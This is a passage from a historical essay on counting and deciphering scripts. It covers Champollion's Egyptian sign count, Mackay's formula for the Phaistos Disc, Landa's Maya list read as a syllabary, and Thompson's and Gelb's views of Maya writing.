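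The date of Champollion's count is uncertain. A popular story places it on his thirty-first birthday, 23 December 1821, while Watkins puts it "rather late in his efforts". Champollion used the figures in his argument in the *Précis* of 1824. If the early date is right, the count did not convince him, because in his letter of September 1822 he still treated the phonetic signs as an exception to the general nature of the script. If he counted later, he had already read the names of Ramesses and Thutmose and had perhaps made his list of interchangeable signs. His opinions in these years are also hard to date. Polis quotes the Egyptologist Marc Gabolde, who finds him swinging from one extreme to the other within months. On either date, the count supported the theory of a mixed script after other evidence had led him to it. It was still useful in 1824, because readers could follow it without knowing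 Coptic.

### What counts as one sign

Champollion's count of 860 Egyptian signs depends on which shapes he treated as the same sign. Many modern handbooks go badly wrong on this point when they state that the script grew from about 700 signs in early times to more than 7,000 under the Greeks and Romans. Collombert, in *Combien y avait-il de hiéroglyphes ?*, traces both numbers to their origins and finds that they should not have been compared.

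The 700 comes from the sign list in Gardiner's grammar, which has 769 entries, or about 650 without the variants. Gardiner meant to include only the most common signs and warned that he could easily have made the list much longer. The 7,000 comes from the catalogue of the French archaeological institute's printing house in Cairo, which has some fifteen signs on each of 490 pages. A printer needs a separate piece of type for every shape that may appear in an inscription of any period. On the first page of the catalogue, the same seated man appears facing right and left, with his hand open and closed, and with one arm hanging instead of bent. These differences do not change the sign's reading. Collombert compares the practice to counting a *b* in Times New Roman and a *b* in Courier as two letters.

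Small details of a sign sometimes matter. A seated king may hold a flail or a sceptre without any effect on the reading, but with the white crown he is the determinative for "king of Upper Egypt", and with the red crown, for "king of Lower Egypt". A scholar who cannot read the texts has no sure way to tell that the crown matters and the flail does not. Scholars therefore cannot count the signs accurately until they have made some progress in deciphering the script, even though the count is supposed to come first.

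Collombert counts two shapes as different signs only if they differ in meaning or sound. By that definition, he found more than 1,000 signs in the Pyramid Texts, religious texts from royal tombs of the third millennium BC, and over 400 more in a quick survey of other inscriptions from the period. He estimates that the script had 1,500 to 2,000 signs in early times and 2,000 to 2,500 under the Greeks and Romans. A looser definition would give thousands or even tens of thousands.

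Part of this growth appears only because more texts survive from the later period, but some of it is real. When horses and chariots reached Egypt, scribes made hieroglyphs for them. In principle they could make a sign for anything they could draw, so the script never had a fixed inventory. Signs also fell out of fashion. Early scribes often wrote "mouse" with a picture of a mouse, while later ones tended to spell the word by sound and add a picture of an animal skin, a determinative used for any four-legged animal.

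The thresholds make sense only for signs in common use. For Egyptian, Collombert puts these at about 600 in every period. Any large body of texts adds 200 to 500 more that suit its subject. Applying the thresholds to an inventory of 2,500 signs might well have put Egyptian in the same class as Chinese, because a Chinese reader uses close to that number of characters every day. The comparison would be unfair, because large Chinese dictionaries contain some 50,000 characters, mostly rare or obsolete.

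### Estimating the signs that a text leaves out

A count can also be too low. A short text will not contain every sign of its script, so a scholar with few texts has to estimate how many are missing. The crystallographer Alan Mackay devised a simple way to do this for the Phaistos Disc, an undeciphered clay disc from Bronze Age Crete. Its maker stamped 241 signs into the clay, using 45 different signs. In *On the Type-Fount of the Phaistos Disc*, Mackay (1964) calculated that the full set had about ten more.

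If L is the length of the text and A the number of different signs in it, then the estimated total T is

T = L × A / (L − A)

For the disc, the formula gives 241 × 45 / 196, or about 55 signs. That would suit a syllabary, assuming the disc carries writing at all. The English sentence "The priests promised the young king their support" has 42 letters, 15 of them different. The formula therefore estimates an alphabet of 42 × 15 / 27, or about 23 letters, which is close to the actual 26.

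To see what the formula assumes, turn it around:

A = T × L / (T + L)

A text with as many signs as the script's inventory should contain about half of the inventory, and a text nine times as long should contain about nine tenths. These figures assume that the frequencies of the signs vary like the lengths of the pieces of a stick broken at random points, with a few common signs and many rare ones. If all the signs were equally common, a text of 241 signs would have about an 80 percent chance of containing every sign in a set of 45, and the best estimate for the disc would be 45, with none missing. Mackay checked his calculation on several known scripts, which gives his assumption some support.

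The formula does not hold for the Rosetta Stone. The text has 1,419 signs, 166 of them different, from which the formula gives a total of 188, less than a third of the 600 that were in common use. With 66 different signs, it would give 69, and Egyptian would look like a syllabary. By the same formula, a text of that length in a script with 600 signs should contain about 420 different ones.

There are two likely reasons for the failure. First, the decree repeats the same names, titles and phrases, so it is a less varied sample than its length suggests. Second, letters and syllabic signs appear in texts on any subject, but many word signs and determinatives appear only when the subject calls for them. A decree about a king and his priests would probably omit many of these. An estimate from one text will therefore tend to be too low for a mixed script like Egyptian, and only texts on a range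 of subjects can correct it.

### Why the Maya count did not settle the matter

Maya scholars had the opposite difficulty, since their catalogues combined texts from very different times and places. The American scholar William Gates based *An Outline Dictionary of Maya Glyphs* (1931) on only the three bark-paper books then known. Günther Zimmermann's 1956 catalogue also covered these books. In 1962 the British archaeologist Eric Thompson, the most influential Maya scholar of his generation, replaced both with a catalogue that included the stone inscriptions. It has just over 860 entries, almost the same as Champollion's total for Egyptian. Yuri Knorozov's list, published a year later, has about 540.

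The counts of 860 and 540 differ largely because compilers disagree about which shapes are variants of the same sign. Variants are especially hard to identify in Maya writing because scribes gave many signs a second form as the head of a person, animal or god. The longer lists also contain signs that no single scribe would have used together, because the texts span many centuries and dozens of cities. Specialists usually estimate that a few hundred signs were in use at any one time, with 200 to 300 a common estimate.

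All of these numbers are too low for a script with one sign per word and too high for an alphabet or a syllabary with one sign for each of about eighty syllables. But Maya scribes had several signs for many syllables, about 200 syllabic signs in all, so even a perfect count of the syllabic signs alone would have suggested far more syllables than Mayan has.

Thompson knew the figures as well as anyone, and they did not contradict his view that the glyphs mainly expressed ideas and religious associations. Hundreds of signs are too few for all the words of a language, but they may be enough for a code that deals with a limited subject, and he thought the texts were mostly about the calendar, the stars and the gods. Modern road signs are such a code, and so is the system that Horapollo imagined. Leal's figures for Horapollo's first hundred chapters add up to 172 hieroglyphs, very close to the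 166 on the Rosetta Stone, even though Horapollo was describing symbols and the Stone records a language. The number of Maya glyphs also gave Thompson a fair reason to reject the rival view that Landa had recorded a true alphabet.

The same objection had been harder to make about Egyptian in the 1820s, because the Greek text of the Rosetta Stone showed what the hieroglyphs were about. A code of 166 symbols with fixed meanings could hardly express the dates, privileges and instructions in a royal decree unless its users combined the symbols so freely that they had in effect invented a language. The Maya inscriptions had no such translation. As long as scholars could believe that the inscriptions dealt with a narrow subject, a few hundred signs fitted Thompson's theory about as well as they fitted a mixed script.

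## Landa's Maya "alphabet" and why it is a syllabary

Maya scholars had no bilingual inscription, but from 1864 they had a list of about thirty glyphs with sounds written next to them. The list comes from an account of Yucatán that Diego de Landa (1524–1579), a Franciscan friar and later bishop there, wrote in Spain about 1566. The list was the best evidence anybody had of how the script worked, but most people who used it got nonsense or concluded that Maya writing was not phonetic at all.

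Landa did great harm to the people who could have explained the script to him. Sanchez-Perry (2025), in a review of *The Friar and the Maya*, a new edition of Landa's account, describes how Landa tortured Maya he suspected of practicing their old religion, in a campaign that stopped in 1562. The authorities cleared him, and he became bishop in 1572. Just before his list of signs, Landa reports that the Maya wrote about their ancient affairs and their sciences in "characters or letters". He says that the friars found many books written in these characters, saw only superstition and falsehoods of the devil in them, and burned them all, which caused the Maya much pain.

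It is uncertain who wrote the signs for Landa. Candidates include Nachi Cocom, a Maya lord whom Landa names as an informant, and Gaspar Antonio Chi, an interpreter. The surviving manuscript is itself a copy. According to its latest editors, several scribes copied it from parts of a larger collection, now lost, so its glyphs are copies of copies.

### The interview

Every phonetic script that Landa is likely to have known was an alphabet. He seems to have gone through the Spanish letters one by one and asked for the Maya equivalent of each. Nobody recorded the conversation, but this reconstruction explains his results very well. People normally ask for a letter by saying its name, which in Spanish is a syllable or two, such as *be* for B and *ele* for L. A Maya scribe had a sign for the syllable *be* but none for the bare sound *b*, so he wrote the syllables he heard.

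Landa's three examples show this best.

| Word | Landa's labels | What he probably said | What the signs stand for |
|---|---|---|---|
| *le*, "noose" | e, l, e, lé | "ele, e, le" | *e-le-e-le* |
| *ha*, "water" | a, h, a | "hache, a" | *a-che-a* |
| *ma in kati*, "I do not want to" | ma, i, n, ka, ti | the phrase itself | *ma-i-n(e)-ka-ti* |

Landa had explained to the Maya that *le* consists of two letters. To his surprise, they wrote it with three and then added what he calls "the joined part". But a person who spells the word aloud in Spanish names each letter and then says the whole word: "ele, e, le". A scribe taking dictation would write *e-le* for the name of L, *e* for the name of E, and *le* for the word. The manuscript has these four signs in this order. The "joined part" is the whole word and would have been enough to write it.

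Tulane University explains the same signs as the name *ele* written twice. That would also produce the sequence, but Landa presents it as a spelling of the word *le*, which fits the first explanation better.

Landa noticed the extra *e* and attributed it to a Maya habit of giving L the vowel that comes before it. The *e* actually came from the Spanish name of the letter, which he had just pronounced.

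The same thing happened with *ha*. The Spanish name of H is *hache*, with a silent *h*, so the scribe heard *a-che* and then *a*. Landa remarks that H has an *a* before it, which is true only of the Spanish name. If this reconstruction is right, the sign he labels H in this example stands for *che* and has no *h* sound, so anyone who later read it as an H would misread it.

Landa did not spell out *ma in kati*, and the scribe wrote the phrase as it sounded. *Ma* means "not", *in* means "I", and the remaining two signs write the verb. Landa labels three of the five signs with syllables. The *n* must have had a vowel too, presumably the *e* of its Spanish name *ene*, which the reader would drop, just as he drops the last vowel of *ba-la-ma*. Landa may simply have asked for the phrase, since he translates it correctly and offers it as an example, though Tulane University presumes that the scribe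 had lost patience and was refusing to go on.

The list itself also suggests a syllabary, because besides C and K it has signs labelled *ca*, *cu* and *ku*. An alphabet does not need a sign for *cu*, because C and U already spell it. Landa also complained that the characters went on "in infinitum" and that the script was too cumbersome for him to give more than an A, B, C. The number of Maya syllabic signs would give that impression to a man who expected about twenty-five letters.

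Landa recorded genuine signs, and the sounds he wrote beside them are mostly close to the real ones, but he mistook a sample of a syllabary for an alphabet. Reading his B as *be* and his L as *le* removes most of the oddities that he blamed on the Maya.

### Readers who took the list for an alphabet

Charles Étienne Brasseur de Bourbourg, a French clergyman, came across the manuscript in the library of the Royal Academy of History in Madrid in 1862 or 1863 and published it in 1864 with a French translation. Kettunen and Helmke write that scholars then thought they had the Rosetta Stone of Maya studies.

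Anyone who tried to use the list as an alphabet ran into two problems. They would look for the word *balam* spelled B, A, L, A, M and never find it, and most of the signs in any text were missing from the list. They could leave gaps or treat the unfamiliar signs as variants of Landa's letters. The American linguist Daniel Brinton (1870), in *The Ancient Phonetic Alphabet of Yucatan*, preferred to treat them as variants. He expected many, but perhaps no more than the Roman letters have.

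Soon after the list appeared, Brasseur tried to interpret several pages of the Troano manuscript, one of the few surviving Maya books. Although he had phonetic values to work with, he treated the letters as symbols. According to Brinton, he explained each one as an "expressive image" of a catastrophe that had sunk part of the American continent and left the West Indies behind. He also believed that Maya and Aztec were the same language and came from Germanic roots. Brinton thought the theories so wild that he was almost afraid to state them.

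Hyacinthe de Charencey, another French scholar, was much more careful, and in 1870 Brinton praised his reasoning. Charencey studied two groups of glyphs from a tablet at Palenque. He read the first as *h*, *o*, *nab* and *ku*, for the god Hunabku, and the second as *u*, *ku*, *ku*, *l*, *ca* and *nab*, for "of the Kukulcan", the feathered serpent. People in Yucatán began to worship Kukulcan only after the ninth century, so Brinton noted that the reading, if correct, would make the monuments of Palenque later than that. The tablet is actually from the end of the seventh century.

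Charencey was right to expect Maya writing to mix word signs and sound signs. But he let himself read each sign as a single letter, a syllable or a whole word (such as *nab*, "palm of the hand"), and he started from the right, whereas Maya texts normally run from the left. He also accepted "Honabku" as a match for "Hunabku", the name of a god, and with so much freedom such a name was easy to find.

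Failures of this kind damaged the reputation of phonetic readings in general. In *Studies in Central American Picture-Writing* (1881), the astronomer Edward Holden set out to discover whether the glyphs were phonetic, ideographic or a mixture. He "utterly and totally distrusted" the methods of Brasseur and others. He planned to stop if the glyphs were purely phonetic, because he had no time to learn Maya.

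Philipp Valentini drew the most drastic conclusion in his 1880 article "The Landa Alphabet: A Spanish Fabrication". The title is half right, since a Spaniard's questions turned these signs into an alphabet, and there is no evidence that Maya scribes had ever used them as single letters. But Landa did not invent the signs. His *cu*, for instance, occurs in the Maya books. In the same manuscript he also drew the day signs of the calendar, which scholars successfully applied to Maya texts.

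Brasseur was also under suspicion because he had a reputation for treating his sources freely. In 1887 Brinton welcomed a literal edition of the manuscript, published in Madrid in 1884, and cited Valentini as a particularly vigorous example of the general distrust. The new edition let readers check what Brasseur had printed, but they still had to work out what kind of signs these were.

### Brinton, de Rosny and Thomas

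Brinton had already noticed in 1870 that the signs in *ma in kati* had "syllabic values", but he regarded these as extras in a basically alphabetic script. *Daniel Brinton's Letter on Landa's Alphabet* (David Stuart, 2013) reprints what Brinton wrote on 4 March 1879 to Charles Rau, who was preparing a book on a tablet from Palenque. By then Brinton doubted that Landa's signs were an alphabet in the proper sense. He thought they more likely stood for "compound sounds, syllabic or partly so", and were fragments of a much larger stock of phonetic signs. In his view, Landa had "obscured their real purport" by arranging them in the order of the Latin alphabet.

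This is almost exactly the modern view. But Brinton did not apply it to a single glyph, and because his description yielded no readings, it was easy to overlook. Stuart suggests that Valentini's attack may have discouraged Brinton, or that he was too busy, since he soon began to edit a series of Native American literature. By 1895, when Brinton published a primer of Maya hieroglyphs, he was concentrating on the calendar.

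In 1876 Léon de Rosny correctly concluded that the script mixed word signs and sound signs. He also tried to read a pair of signs that refers to a turkey in one of the Maya books. The first sign is Landa's *cu*, and the Yucatec word for "turkey" is *cutz*, so de Rosny suggested that the pair might spell *cutz*. He was right, but one guess is weak evidence, because a pair of ideograms for "turkey" would fit the same passage. To test his reading, de Rosny would have had to give the second sign a sound value and find it in another word, as Yuri Knorozov eventually did.

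Stuart argues that de Rosny's contemporaries cited him widely, although people sometimes say that scholars ignored him. He adds that most researchers in the 1870s and 1880s discussed phonetic signs. The trouble was that they meant different things by the term.

The American scholar Cyrus Thomas went further than Brinton and proposed a series of readings. Stuart credits him with a few good insights, but Thomas mistakenly treated some of the signs as consonants, much as Landa had done. A reader who takes both *ka* and *ku* for K cannot explain why a scribe used one rather than the other. The reader must also supply the vowels, so a couple of signs will fit any word with the right consonants. Champollion's overlong list of letters had left similar room for guesswork, but he had royal names to guide him, and Thomas had nothing comparable.

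Eduard Seler, a German authority on ancient Mexico, was among the critics who used these weak points to attack the phonetic approach. The title of an 1892 article, *Does There Really Exist a Phonetic Key to the Maya Hieroglyphic Writing?*, shows how broad the question had become. Thomas's failures were a good reason to reject his consonants, but not to reject syllables, which he had not tested consistently. Few people at the time separated the two.

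Interest in phonetic readings declined during the 1890s. Stuart blames this partly on the shortage of published texts. Meanwhile, work on the calendar was producing results. According to Kettunen and Helmke, scholars inferred that Maya writing as a whole could not be phonetic because the day signs in Landa's account worked and his alphabet did not. That does not follow, since a syllabary would have failed too if read as an alphabet.

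Sylvanus Morley, the leading American expert of the next generation, admitted in 1915 that there were "undeniable traces of phoneticism" among the glyphs. But he said all attempts to reduce the glyphs to "a phonetic system or alphabet" had "signally failed". He wrote as if a phonetic system would have to be an alphabet or something very similar.

### Blom and Whorf

Frans Blom, a Danish archaeologist who directed the department of Middle American research at Tulane University from 1926 to 1940, first learned from Morley but came to see his approach as a dead end. In December 1928 he wrote to a colleague that he leaned "towards the idea that the glyphs express sound", and that nobody would get further without knowing the Maya language properly. Two months later he was trying to prove this for five or six glyphs. His working notes do not seem to have survived, so it is impossible to tell which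 ones.

In 1933 Blom pointed to evidence independent of Landa. An early colonial report from the city of Mérida states that the Maya had characters "of which each letter was a syllable". Its Spanish writer described the system correctly but gave no signs.

Blom also reconstructed Landa's interview, in *The Conquest of Yucatan* (1936). When the bishop asked for B, pronounced *be*, the Maya drew a footprint, the sign for a road, because *be* is the Yucatec word for "road". For X, pronounced *sh*, they drew a man vomiting, shown as a face with small dots in front of its mouth. The word for vomiting sounded like "shay". Brinton had described both pictures in 1870, as a path with footprints and a face breathing out, but had not connected them with the Maya words. For A, Blom proposed a turtle's head, from *ac*, "turtle".

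Blom may have been the first to link the footprint with the syllable *be*, but he did not claim it as a general value or test it on words in the Maya books. He showed where Landa's signs could have come from, without establishing whether scribes used them the same way in their own writing.

In 1933 the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf attempted a decipherment, publishing an article that gave phonetic values to certain signs. He had been corresponding with Blom since at least 1930, partly about how linguistics could help with the glyphs, and Blom, who had much more experience of the Maya, probably encouraged him. Whorf was right that the script recorded a Mayan language and that some of its signs were phonetic, but his article was full of mistakes and weak arguments, which made it easy for his opponents to attack. Richard Long, who shared the views of Morley and Thompson, published a series of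 objections to it in 1934 in *Maya Research*, a journal that Blom edited.

Hardly anyone tried to defend Whorf's general idea separately from his particular readings. Blom never seriously returned to decipherment, and in 1950 Eric Thompson consigned Whorf to the same "limbo" as Brasseur, de Rosny, Charencey and Thomas, although de Rosny's reading of "turkey" was correct.

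## Eric Thompson's ideographic theory of Maya writing

Thompson dismissed earlier scholars who had read the glyphs phonetically in an appendix to *Maya Hieroglyphic Writing*, his large 1950 study. Norman Hammond, in the obituary *Sir Eric Thompson, 1898-1975* (Hammond 1977), calls the book unsurpassed for a quarter of a century. For decades, specialists used the numbers in Thompson's *A Catalog of Maya Hieroglyphs* (1962) to refer to signs that hardly anyone could read.

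Thompson taught himself Maya hieroglyphics as a student at Cambridge, and in 1926 he began work as an archaeologist at Chichen Itza. A year later he travelled through British Honduras (now Belize) with Faustino Bol, a Mopan Maya. Their long talks convinced him that modern villagers still held many ancient religious ideas, and he came to see those ideas as the key to understanding the script.

Morley had already argued in 1915, in an introduction to the subject that the Smithsonian Institution published, that the glyphs mainly express ideas. Thompson turned this view into a method of decipherment.

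### Mythology as the key

Thompson (1950) thought many glyphs, perhaps most, referred to beliefs about the gods, and that scholars would understand them only by relying heavily on mythology and religious symbolism. If a dog's head appeared in one passage that seemed to be about fire and another that seemed to be about death, he would search Maya and Mexican religion for something that connected dogs with both.

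Thompson explained the signs for the *tun*, a period of 360 days, by linking them to rain. One is the head of the Moan bird, an owl that in Maya belief helped the sky dragons send rain. Rain suggests the rainy season, which suggests the year. Another *tun* sign contains the symbol for jade. Because jade and rain were both precious, he linked this sign to rain and the year too. As confirmation, he added that *tun* can mean "jade". But if it can, the jade sign could simply be a rebus for *tun*, which would not require any link to rain.

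Thompson warned that the religions of the region contain so many conflicting ideas that a scholar could easily find what he was looking for. He described his own explanation of one day sign as a structure of assumptions "with a light bonding of fact". He was reassured by finding the same beliefs over a huge area. People from central Mexico to British Honduras, for instance, told the story of how ants discovered maize. Such a wide spread is decent evidence that a belief is old, but it does not show that a scribe had it in mind when he drew a particular sign.

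The glyph for "west" is a partly opened hand above the sun. Thompson took the hand to mean completion and the whole glyph to mean "end of sun". He noted that this did not correspond to the spoken word, which in Yucatec is *chikin*. But *kin* is the Yucatec word for "sun", so the lower sign supplies the second half of *chikin*. Specialists now read the hand as the syllable *chi*, at least in the Maya books. Thompson had the right meaning and a plausible but mistaken reason for it, as Horapollo did with the goose.

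### How much phonetic writing he accepted

Thompson accepted that the glyphs had some link to speech. He wrote that they usually stood for words, occasionally perhaps for syllables of compound words, but never, so far as anyone knew, for letters. That would make most of them logograms. He believed that the inventors of the script spoke a language close to Yucatec and Chol, and he expected language to play a growing part in decipherment. He also warned readers that he was not a trained linguist.

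Thompson thought that Maya scribes often used the rebus. The general word for "moon" in the lowland languages is *u*, which in several of them also means "his", "her" or "its". In some dates a moon sign stands next to a hand sign that means "completion", where the meaning "moon" would make no sense. He concluded that the scribe had used the moon sign to write the possessive *u*.

Another of his rebuses is much weaker. Scribes could write "twenty days" with either a moon or a frog, and Thompson suggested that the words for the two had once sounded alike. In several Mayan languages, highland and lowland, *po* means "frog" or "toad", and in some highland languages it also means "moon". But the script comes from the lowlands, where he found only a trace of *po* as "moon", in a Chol term for the full moon. He explained that missionaries had compiled the dictionaries, and that their informants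 would have kept quiet about the titles of a moon goddess. This may be true, but it prevents the missing evidence from counting against his suggestion.

Rebus signs alone don't make a syllabary, because each one writes a whole word, whereas a syllabic sign can write part of any word that contains its syllable. The two are hard to tell apart in Maya because, as Thompson remarked, the language has so many words of one syllable. A moon sign that writes *u*, for example, could be either. To find out which it is, a scholar has to look for the sign inside longer words, where its meaning is irrelevant.

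Thompson recognized Landa's *cu* as part of the glyph for "burden", *cuch*, and de Rosny had found the same sign at the start of "turkey", *cutz*. A syllabary would produce this pattern. These were only two examples, but they were a reason to look for more. Thompson, however, had already classed de Rosny's readings as discredited.

Thompson also doubted that the script recorded spoken sentences in full. Some glyphs could change places, apparently without changing the meaning, and one sign for the possessive *u* usually came after the main sign, although in speech *u* comes before the noun. He inferred that scribes wrote only the essential parts, and that a priest who spoke Yucatec, Chol, Tzeltal or Chontal would arrange them and add the missing particles. He suspected that the Maya had no way to write "you counted" or "we shall count". He was wrong about the pronouns, since the five syllabic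 signs that spell "I am your man" on a panel from Piedras Negras include both "I" and "your".

### A fish that means "count"

Thompson's best-known rebus concerns a glyph that connects two dates. Maya inscriptions often give a date, then a number of days, then a second date. Anyone who can read the dates can tell whether the count runs forwards or backwards. A glyph with a fish's head often accompanies the number, and the small signs attached to it differ with the direction of the count. Thompson concluded that the glyph had to mean "count forward to" or "count back to", or something very similar.

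He then looked for a reason why the glyph would show a fish. In Yucatec, *xoc* (pronounced roughly "shoke") is the name of a mythical fish and also means "count". Thompson made this argument in a 1944 paper that Jones, in *The Xoc, the Sharke, and the Sea Dogs*, calls a classic. Jones translates *xoc* as "shark". The argument is better than the one about the frog, because both meanings belong to the same word in the same language, and the dates give independent evidence of the glyph's function.

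But scribes could also write this glyph with the jade symbol instead of the fish. Thompson went back to associations to explain this. He said that jade stood for water, that one of the twenty named days was associated with water, and that the *xoc* fish was the guardian of that day.

Specialists still accept part of this. Lopes, in *A Reading for the "STINGER" Glyph*, reads the shark's head as *xook* in the name of a dynasty's founder. But specialists no longer read the glyph between the dates as "count". They read its forward version as three syllabic signs, *i-u-ti*, "and then it happened", and its backward version as "it had happened". The fish and the jade symbol are interchangeable there because both write the syllable *u*. Thompson had identified the last sign as *ti*, but he took it for the separate word "to".

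The dates could not have revealed the mistake, because a reader who counts forward the stated number of days reaches the same date whether the glyph means "count forward to" or "and then it happened". The arithmetic confirms the glyph's function in the text, but not which word it stands for.

In a passage from *Breaking the Maya Code*, reproduced in Far Outliers' *Wordcatcher Tales Xoc Anagogy* (2013), the archaeologist Michael Coe counts Thompson's reading of the fish among several major advances that Thompson failed to follow up. Coe blames the same way of thinking that produced absurd interpretations of Egyptian hieroglyphs in the first century BC, the time of Diodorus. This is a little harsh, since Thompson looked for words in Maya dictionaries and Diodorus never did the same for Egyptian. But Coe is right that Thompson treated such readings as isolated cases and did not build on them.

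### The case against phonetic spelling

Thompson argued against phonetic spelling largely from its record of failure. He called Landa's alphabet a "will-o'-the-wisp" that had led Brasseur to disaster, and observed that every attempt to apply it had failed. He objected more narrowly to Whorf, rejecting his lines of reasoning rather than his conclusions about the nature of the script, and thought Whorf's work might contain something sound. But he gave Whorf's readings no more credit than Brasseur's.

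Thompson also considered Landa's list unreliable, though not worthless. Like Blom, he supposed that Landa's informant drew things whose names sounded like the letters, such as a road for B, a hand (*kab*) for K and a dog (*pek*) for P. If so, the list contains real signs, but they are pictures that one man thought of during an interview and are weak evidence of how scribes spelled. Thompson found some of them useful and expected them to help with other glyphs. Neither he nor Blom tested the road sign as a syllable in other words.

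Readings based on the calendar, by contrast, had succeeded. An article from the Penn Museum gives the month signs as an example. Landa had recorded the names of the months. The sign for Zotz' is a bat and the sign for Pop is a mat, which is what the two names mean. The signs for Yax and Yaxkin share a prefix, which must therefore stand for the word *yax*, "new" or "green". According to the article, such successes led many Mayanists to conclude that the Maya had no phonetic writing.

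The month signs that the article calls ideographic are logograms, or signs for whole words. A picture of a bat can name the month Zotz' only for people who call a bat *zotz'*. Logograms are not evidence against phonetic spelling, since a mixed script has both.

Thompson remained confident in this argument well into the 1950s, when he attacked Knorozov's syllabic readings. In *Systems of Hieroglyphic Writing in Middle America and Methods of Deciphering Them* (1959), he regretted that nobody had "both a thorough grasp of the subject and an unbiased attitude".

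### Dates, the moon and the nine lords

The work on the calendar was excellent. Ernst Förstemann was head librarian of the royal library in Dresden, which owned one of the surviving Maya books. He published a reproduction of it in 1880, when he was 58, and spent much of the rest of his life studying the glyphs. The Penn Museum credits him with turning away from Landa's alphabet and concentrating on the numbers and the day and month signs that Landa had also recorded.

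In the Dresden book, columns of numbers stand between dates. Förstemann showed that a dot is one, a bar is five and a lens-shaped sign is zero, and that the places in a column, from the bottom up, count single days, 20 days, 360 days and 7,200 days. A column that reads 3, 4, 11 from the top would therefore mean:

3 × 360 + 4 × 20 + 11 = 1,171 days

The Maya named each day with a number from 1 to 13 and one of twenty names. Both advance every day, so a combination returns only after 260 days. A count of 1,171 days from 1 Ahau must end on 2 Chuen, because 1,171 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 13, which moves the number from 1 to 2, and a remainder of 11 when divided by 20, which moves the name eleven places from Ahau to Chuen. If Förstemann had been wrong about the numbers, a column would have led to the right day only about once in 260 tries.

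By 1887 he had found the day from which the Maya counted their dates, and in 1894 he read seven dates on monuments at Copan. J. Thompson Goodman, a newspaper owner from Nevada who gave Mark Twain his start as a journalist, published most of the signs that write numbers as heads in 1897. (Thompson was sure that Goodman had also used Förstemann's results without acknowledging them.)

In 1905 Goodman proposed a correlation, a way to convert Maya dates into European ones. Adding 584,283 to the number of days in a Maya date gives the Julian day, a running count of days that astronomers use. Other scholars rejected his correlation for more than twenty years. The Yucatecan scholar Juan Martínez Hernández revived it in 1926, and the next year Thompson tested it against Maya records of the moon and Venus. Thompson first changed the number to 584,285, but by 1950 he had returned to Goodman's figure.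 A rival correlation by Herbert Spinden used 489,384, which makes every Maya date about 260 years earlier. Hammond wrote in 1977 that scholars had almost universally adopted Thompson's version.

In the 1920s John Teeple, a chemical engineer, proved that some of the signs that follow a date give the age of the moon and that another gives its place in a group of six moons. Thompson explained another glyph in the same part of the text. It has nine forms, one for each of the nine Lords of the Night, gods who ruled the nights in turn. All but the last two places of a date count multiples of 360 days, and 360 is divisible by nine. Only the last two places therefore affect which god is due, and anyone can calculate it. On one monument at Pusilha, the carver put the ninth god where the first should have been. Thompson wondered whether the Maya made such obvious errors deliberately, perhaps because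 they thought that perfection belonged to the gods.

None of this required anyone to read Maya aloud. A tourist who knows no Finnish can read the years on a Finnish gravestone and work out how long somebody lived without learning anything about Finnish spelling. Numerals are also the part of a script closest to true ideograms, since a bar means five whether the reader speaks Yucatec, Chol or English. They were therefore a poor sample for judging the other signs, much as foreign names had been in Egypt.

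In 1915 Morley estimated that three-fifths of what the inscriptions contained lay outside the dates, and he expected this part to describe events. But according to the Penn Museum, scholars were so interested in the calendar that they often did not bother to draw the glyphs between the dates. Their copies therefore lacked much of the evidence needed by anyone trying to read the glyphs phonetically.

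### Peaceful priests and impersonal texts

Thompson's view of the script also depended on his view of the people who used it. He pictured the Classic Maya as peaceful farmers ruled by priests devoted to astronomy. He thought their cities were gathering places for worship, markets and courts of justice rather than true cities, and Hammond credits him with the term "ceremonial center". He supposed the Maya fought wars mainly to capture victims for sacrifice.

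Thompson based his view of the Maya character partly on what he had seen in modern villages, where the judge in a minor case tried to satisfy both sides. He also cited the visit of two friars to the independent Maya of Tayasal in the seventeenth century. One of them smashed the chief idol, and the Maya still let them stay and say mass. Thompson concluded that the Maya valued moderation and disliked self-assertion. He therefore reasoned that their monuments, unlike those of almost every other civilization, would not celebrate the deeds of individuals. He called the inscriptions "utterly impersonal records" of the calendar, astronomy and religion.

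This fitted his theory of the script well. Priests who wrote for other priests about gods and time could use allusions that only they understood, and they had little need to spell out names or ordinary sentences. The inscriptions were longest around AD 692, and Thompson thought this was because the astronomers were then arguing about the length of the year and the best way to record the moon.

But part of the reasoning was circular. Thompson admitted that he had no direct evidence of government by priests. He inferred it from the lack of fortifications, the amount of religious building and the absence of references to worldly activities. Yet he could not read most of the texts in which such references might appear, and he predicted that they would contain none because he believed that priests had ruled. Many sculptures show captives at a fraction of the size of the main figure, which could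 have made him doubt that belief, but he took the main figures for gods or people impersonating them.

Thompson did think that scholars might eventually recognize titles and the names of individuals in the short texts beside painted figures or in the small, often incised glyphs on certain monuments, "notably at Piedras Negras". Proskouriakoff's study of that city's monuments, published ten years later, persuaded him that he had been wrong to think the inscriptions lacked history.

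## Gelb's classification of writing and the place it gave Maya

While Eric Thompson was interpreting the Maya glyphs through religion, Ignace J. Gelb reached an equally low estimate of their phonetic content from a general theory of writing. Gelb (1907–1985), a Polish-American specialist in ancient Mesopotamia at the University of Chicago, published *A Study of Writing* in 1952 and a revised edition in 1963. Many people regard him as the founder of the scientific study of scripts. He had worked on deciphering the so-called Hittite hieroglyphs of ancient Anatolia, so he knew from experience how a script that combines word signs with syllabic signs works, but he did not think Maya writing was a script of this kind.

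### One road to the alphabet

Gelb arranged the world's scripts in stages. He reserved the term "full writing" for scripts that systematically record language, and called the earlier stages forerunners.

| Stage | What the signs do | Some of Gelb's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Forerunners of writing | convey meanings or jog the memory, with at most occasional sound spellings | North American picture-writing, Aztec, Maya |
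| Word-syllabic | stand for words and syllables | Sumerian, Egyptian, Hittite hieroglyphs, Chinese |
| Syllabic | stand for syllables | Cypriot, Japanese syllabic signs, Phoenician |
| Alphabetic | stand for single sounds | Greek, Latin, the scripts of India and Ethiopia |

Gelb's principle of unidirectional development was that writing passes through the last three stages only in this order. A script could stop at any stage, as Chinese had. It could begin as a syllabary or an alphabet only if its makers had borrowed, directly or indirectly, from a script that had been through the earlier stages.

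That exception makes the principle hard to test. Korean scholars designed an alphabet in the 1440s with no Korean syllabary before it, but they knew other scripts, so Gelb could count theirs as borrowed. Most scripts have an ancestor or model. Only a few peoples seem to have invented writing independently, and the Maya and their neighbours are among them.

Gelb's classification had room for mixed scripts, so a lack of room was not why he excluded Maya. His word-syllabic class, which most Mayanists now call logosyllabic, describes Maya very well. Moving Maya into that class would also have been consistent with his principle. It would have added another independent script that combined word signs with syllable signs, from a continent with no contact with Mesopotamia or China.

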